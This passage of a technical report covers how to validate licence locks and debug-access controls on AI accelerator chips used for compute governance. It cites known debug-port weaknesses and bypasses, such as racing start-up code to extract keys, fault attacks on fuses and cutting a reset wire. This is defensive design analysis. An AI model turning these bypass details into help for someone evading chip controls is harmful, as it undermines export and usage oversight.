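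The team therefore has to repeat the full set of functional tests on locked parts, with production keys and firmware. If 300 randomly chosen parts all pass, the formula used for teardown sampling gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chips would fail. The sample should include several manufacturing batches. Testing more parts can't rule out a design error that the tests don't trigger.

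A failure on a locked part is hard to diagnose because the engineers can't observe its internal state. They can change an open sample's settings one at a time towards the locked configuration until the failure appears. They can also replay the same sequence in the emulator. If neither works, they may have to move the failed part to the RMA state, though the change could hide the fault.

### Testing the lock itself

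A chip can perform every licensing function correctly and still have an open debug port. The team therefore needs a separate set of tests, which the chip usually passes by blocking an operation.

| Test | Pass condition | Known failure of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Try every port throughout start-up | Only approved commands work | A chip that left JTAG open while its permanent start-up code ran |
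| Write to every register software can reach | No write changes the licence state | The hidden iPhone registers |
| Unlock debug, then lock it again | Every settings lock is still closed | OpenPiton's cleared locks |
| Use every reset and rescue mode | The strictest access rules apply | The RP2350's rescue reset |
| Send blank, altered, reused and wrong-chip permissions | The chip refuses them all | Caliptra's blank key hashes |
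| Disturb the chip as it reads its fuses | Debug stays closed | The RP2350's power-on fault |

GCVE's *On-Chip Debug and Test Interface With Improper Access Control*, a copy of MITRE's entry on this weakness, lists the start-up failure as CVE-2019-18827. The port stayed open long enough for an attacker to race the start-up code and extract encryption keys. A tester who waited for the chip to finish starting might have found the port closed.

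Checking the whole start-up period takes time but little labour. If a chip takes 100 milliseconds to start, testing the port at intervals of 10 microseconds requires 10,000 attempts. At three seconds per restart, a machine can finish in a little over eight hours, but it would have to repeat the run for each type of reset.

Testing life-cycle state changes uses up chips, because the fuses that record the state can't be reset. A design with eight states has 56 possible moves from one state to another, and most of them should fail. If a forbidden move succeeds, the tester needs another chip. The team should also cut the power partway through each permitted move to check whether this leaves the fuses in a pattern that the chip misreads.

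GCVE recommends checking before and after manufacture that debug ports aren't open by default. It also recommends fuzzing (sending large numbers of random or malformed commands), but rates its effectiveness as only moderate. A random command is very unlikely to include a correct 128-bit key, so fuzzing would probably have missed the ProASIC3's factory mode. Testers should also work from the design files.

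### Attack testing and limited release

The maker's own team tends to test the attacks it had in mind when it designed the chip, so outside specialists should get locked chips, the design documents and enough time to prepare new attacks before the chip is widely deployed. A month may not be enough, since the RP2350's public challenge had no winner until Raspberry Pi extended it.

At $30,000 each, 100 accelerators would cost $3 million, and testers would destroy some while learning how to attack them. The maker could instead put the licence block on a small test chip and hand out thousands of copies. Outsiders could then attack the block thoroughly, but a smaller group would still have to test the block's connections to the real accelerator.

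A hacking contest that nobody wins is only modest evidence that a chip is secure. A government that found an attack would probably keep it secret, and a $20,000 prize is tiny compared with the value of evading limits on a $3 billion cluster. A successful entry is more informative, if it comes while the maker can still change the design.

After testing, the maker could first release a few thousand chips to owners it can inspect, and supply whole clusters later. Each chip would send a short signed health report with a fixed set of fields, such as its life-cycle state, firmware version, number of debug unlocks, self-test result, and counts of rejected licences and fault alarms. The report must not let whoever requests it choose memory contents to include, since that would make it another debug port. Daily totals would reveal less about the owner's work than hourly ones.

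The owner could block these reports. A licence issuer could then require a recent report with each renewal, though an honest owner with a broken network connection would need a way to recover.

Returned chips allow closer examination. The regulator should first cancel each chip's identity. The maker can then open the chips for failure analysis and send some to a laboratory for teardown. The laboratory would look for worn or misread fuses, and for damage that suggests a fault attack. Returned chips help the maker improve reliability, but they can't replace random inspections, because an owner who has tampered with a chip is unlikely to send it back.

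### What a tight schedule puts at risk

Customers notice when an accelerator gives wrong answers or runs slowly, so a maker can't skip the tests for those faults without hurting its sales. An open debug port doesn't affect ordinary work, and few customers would complain about an allowance that never runs out. Under pressure, a team can drop the tests for these last two faults and still ship a chip that appears to work.

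A team might be tempted to skip the repeat tests on locked parts, because they look like duplicates of tests the samples have already passed. It might also check properties in RTL but not in the final gate-level netlist, test only the normal start-up sequence, or stop attack testing after a month without findings. It might keep a debug unlock in the first production chips in case something goes wrong, then find that it can't remove the unlock from chips it has sold.

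There is little direct evidence of how often teams take these shortcuts. But a one-year deadline like the one in the Chip Security Act would put teams under real time pressure if a regulator applied it to new hardware. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* notes that designing and verifying a security architecture often takes months before manufacture begins. Each new version of the silicon also changes the circuit, so the team has to repeat both the tests on locked parts and the tests of the lock.

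If the deadline can't move, the maker can reduce what it has to validate by shipping the licence block with fewer features and no debug unlock, or it can supply fewer chips until attack testing ends. Both options have a commercial cost, but they are safer than putting an untested lock on 100,000 chips.

### Permanent closure, signed unlock or a separate chip

A maker has three main choices for the licence block once development ends. It can close test and debug access permanently, allow a signed unlock, or move the licence function to a small security chip beside the accelerator.

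| | Permanent closure | Signed unlock | Separate security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team must validate | That nothing opens the block | That each permission opens only what it should and closes again afterwards | The security chip, its link to the accelerator and the circuit that obeys it |
| What happens if the licence function fails | The owner replaces the accelerator | Engineers can examine it in place | The owner replaces a cheap part |
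| Main remaining danger | Injected faults that force the port open | Those faults, and misuse of the signing keys | Attacks on the link or the obeying circuit |
| Best use | A small block that rarely needs repair | Large arithmetic units | A function shared by several accelerator models |

Permanent closure is the easiest option to validate because every attempt to open the block should fail. With a signed unlock, the team also has to test the cases where the attempt should succeed. If there are eight access levels, as in Caliptra, the team has to determine what each level exposes, whether it can change the licence state, and what stays changed after the session ends.

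The maker can keep open samples of the final version, with sample keys, to help engineers investigate later faults in a closed block. If a customer reports that the block rejects a genuine licence, engineers can try to reproduce the problem on a sample. They would still struggle with a defect found in only one chip, but such defects should be rare in such a small block.

Specialists can test a separate security chip apart from the accelerator. The chip is small and cheap enough for them to attack many copies, and the maker can keep the same design when the accelerator changes. This approach is practical, since OpenTitan's design exists as a stand-alone security microcontroller, and *Mjolnir* reports that OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks.

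The difficulty is ensuring that the security chip controls the accelerator. If it does so through a reset wire on the circuit board, the owner can cut the wire and supply the voltage that keeps the accelerator running. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to send the security chip a fresh random number at intervals, check the signed reply, and stop if no valid reply arrives. Each accelerator should accept replies only from the security chip it is paired with, because otherwise one security chip could authorize a whole cluster.

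The accelerator therefore still needs a protected circuit to check the replies. That circuit would hold a public key, a random number and a timer, and an owner with scan access could change any of them. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* describes an on-chip alternative, CITADEL, which controls other blocks through extensions to their test wrappers and can hold them in reset. CITADEL avoids a wire on the circuit board, but its security function depends on the test circuitry that a governance chip has to lock.

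For a new accelerator, the best choice looks like permanently closing debug and test access to the licence block while allowing a signed unlock for the arithmetic units. This keeps most of the access engineers need for repairs, and the lock on the licence block has no exceptions to test. A separate security chip makes more sense if rival states want to examine the security function themselves, because they could test thousands of copies without seeing the rest of the accelerator's design. They would still have to inspect the circuit that checks the separate chip's replies.
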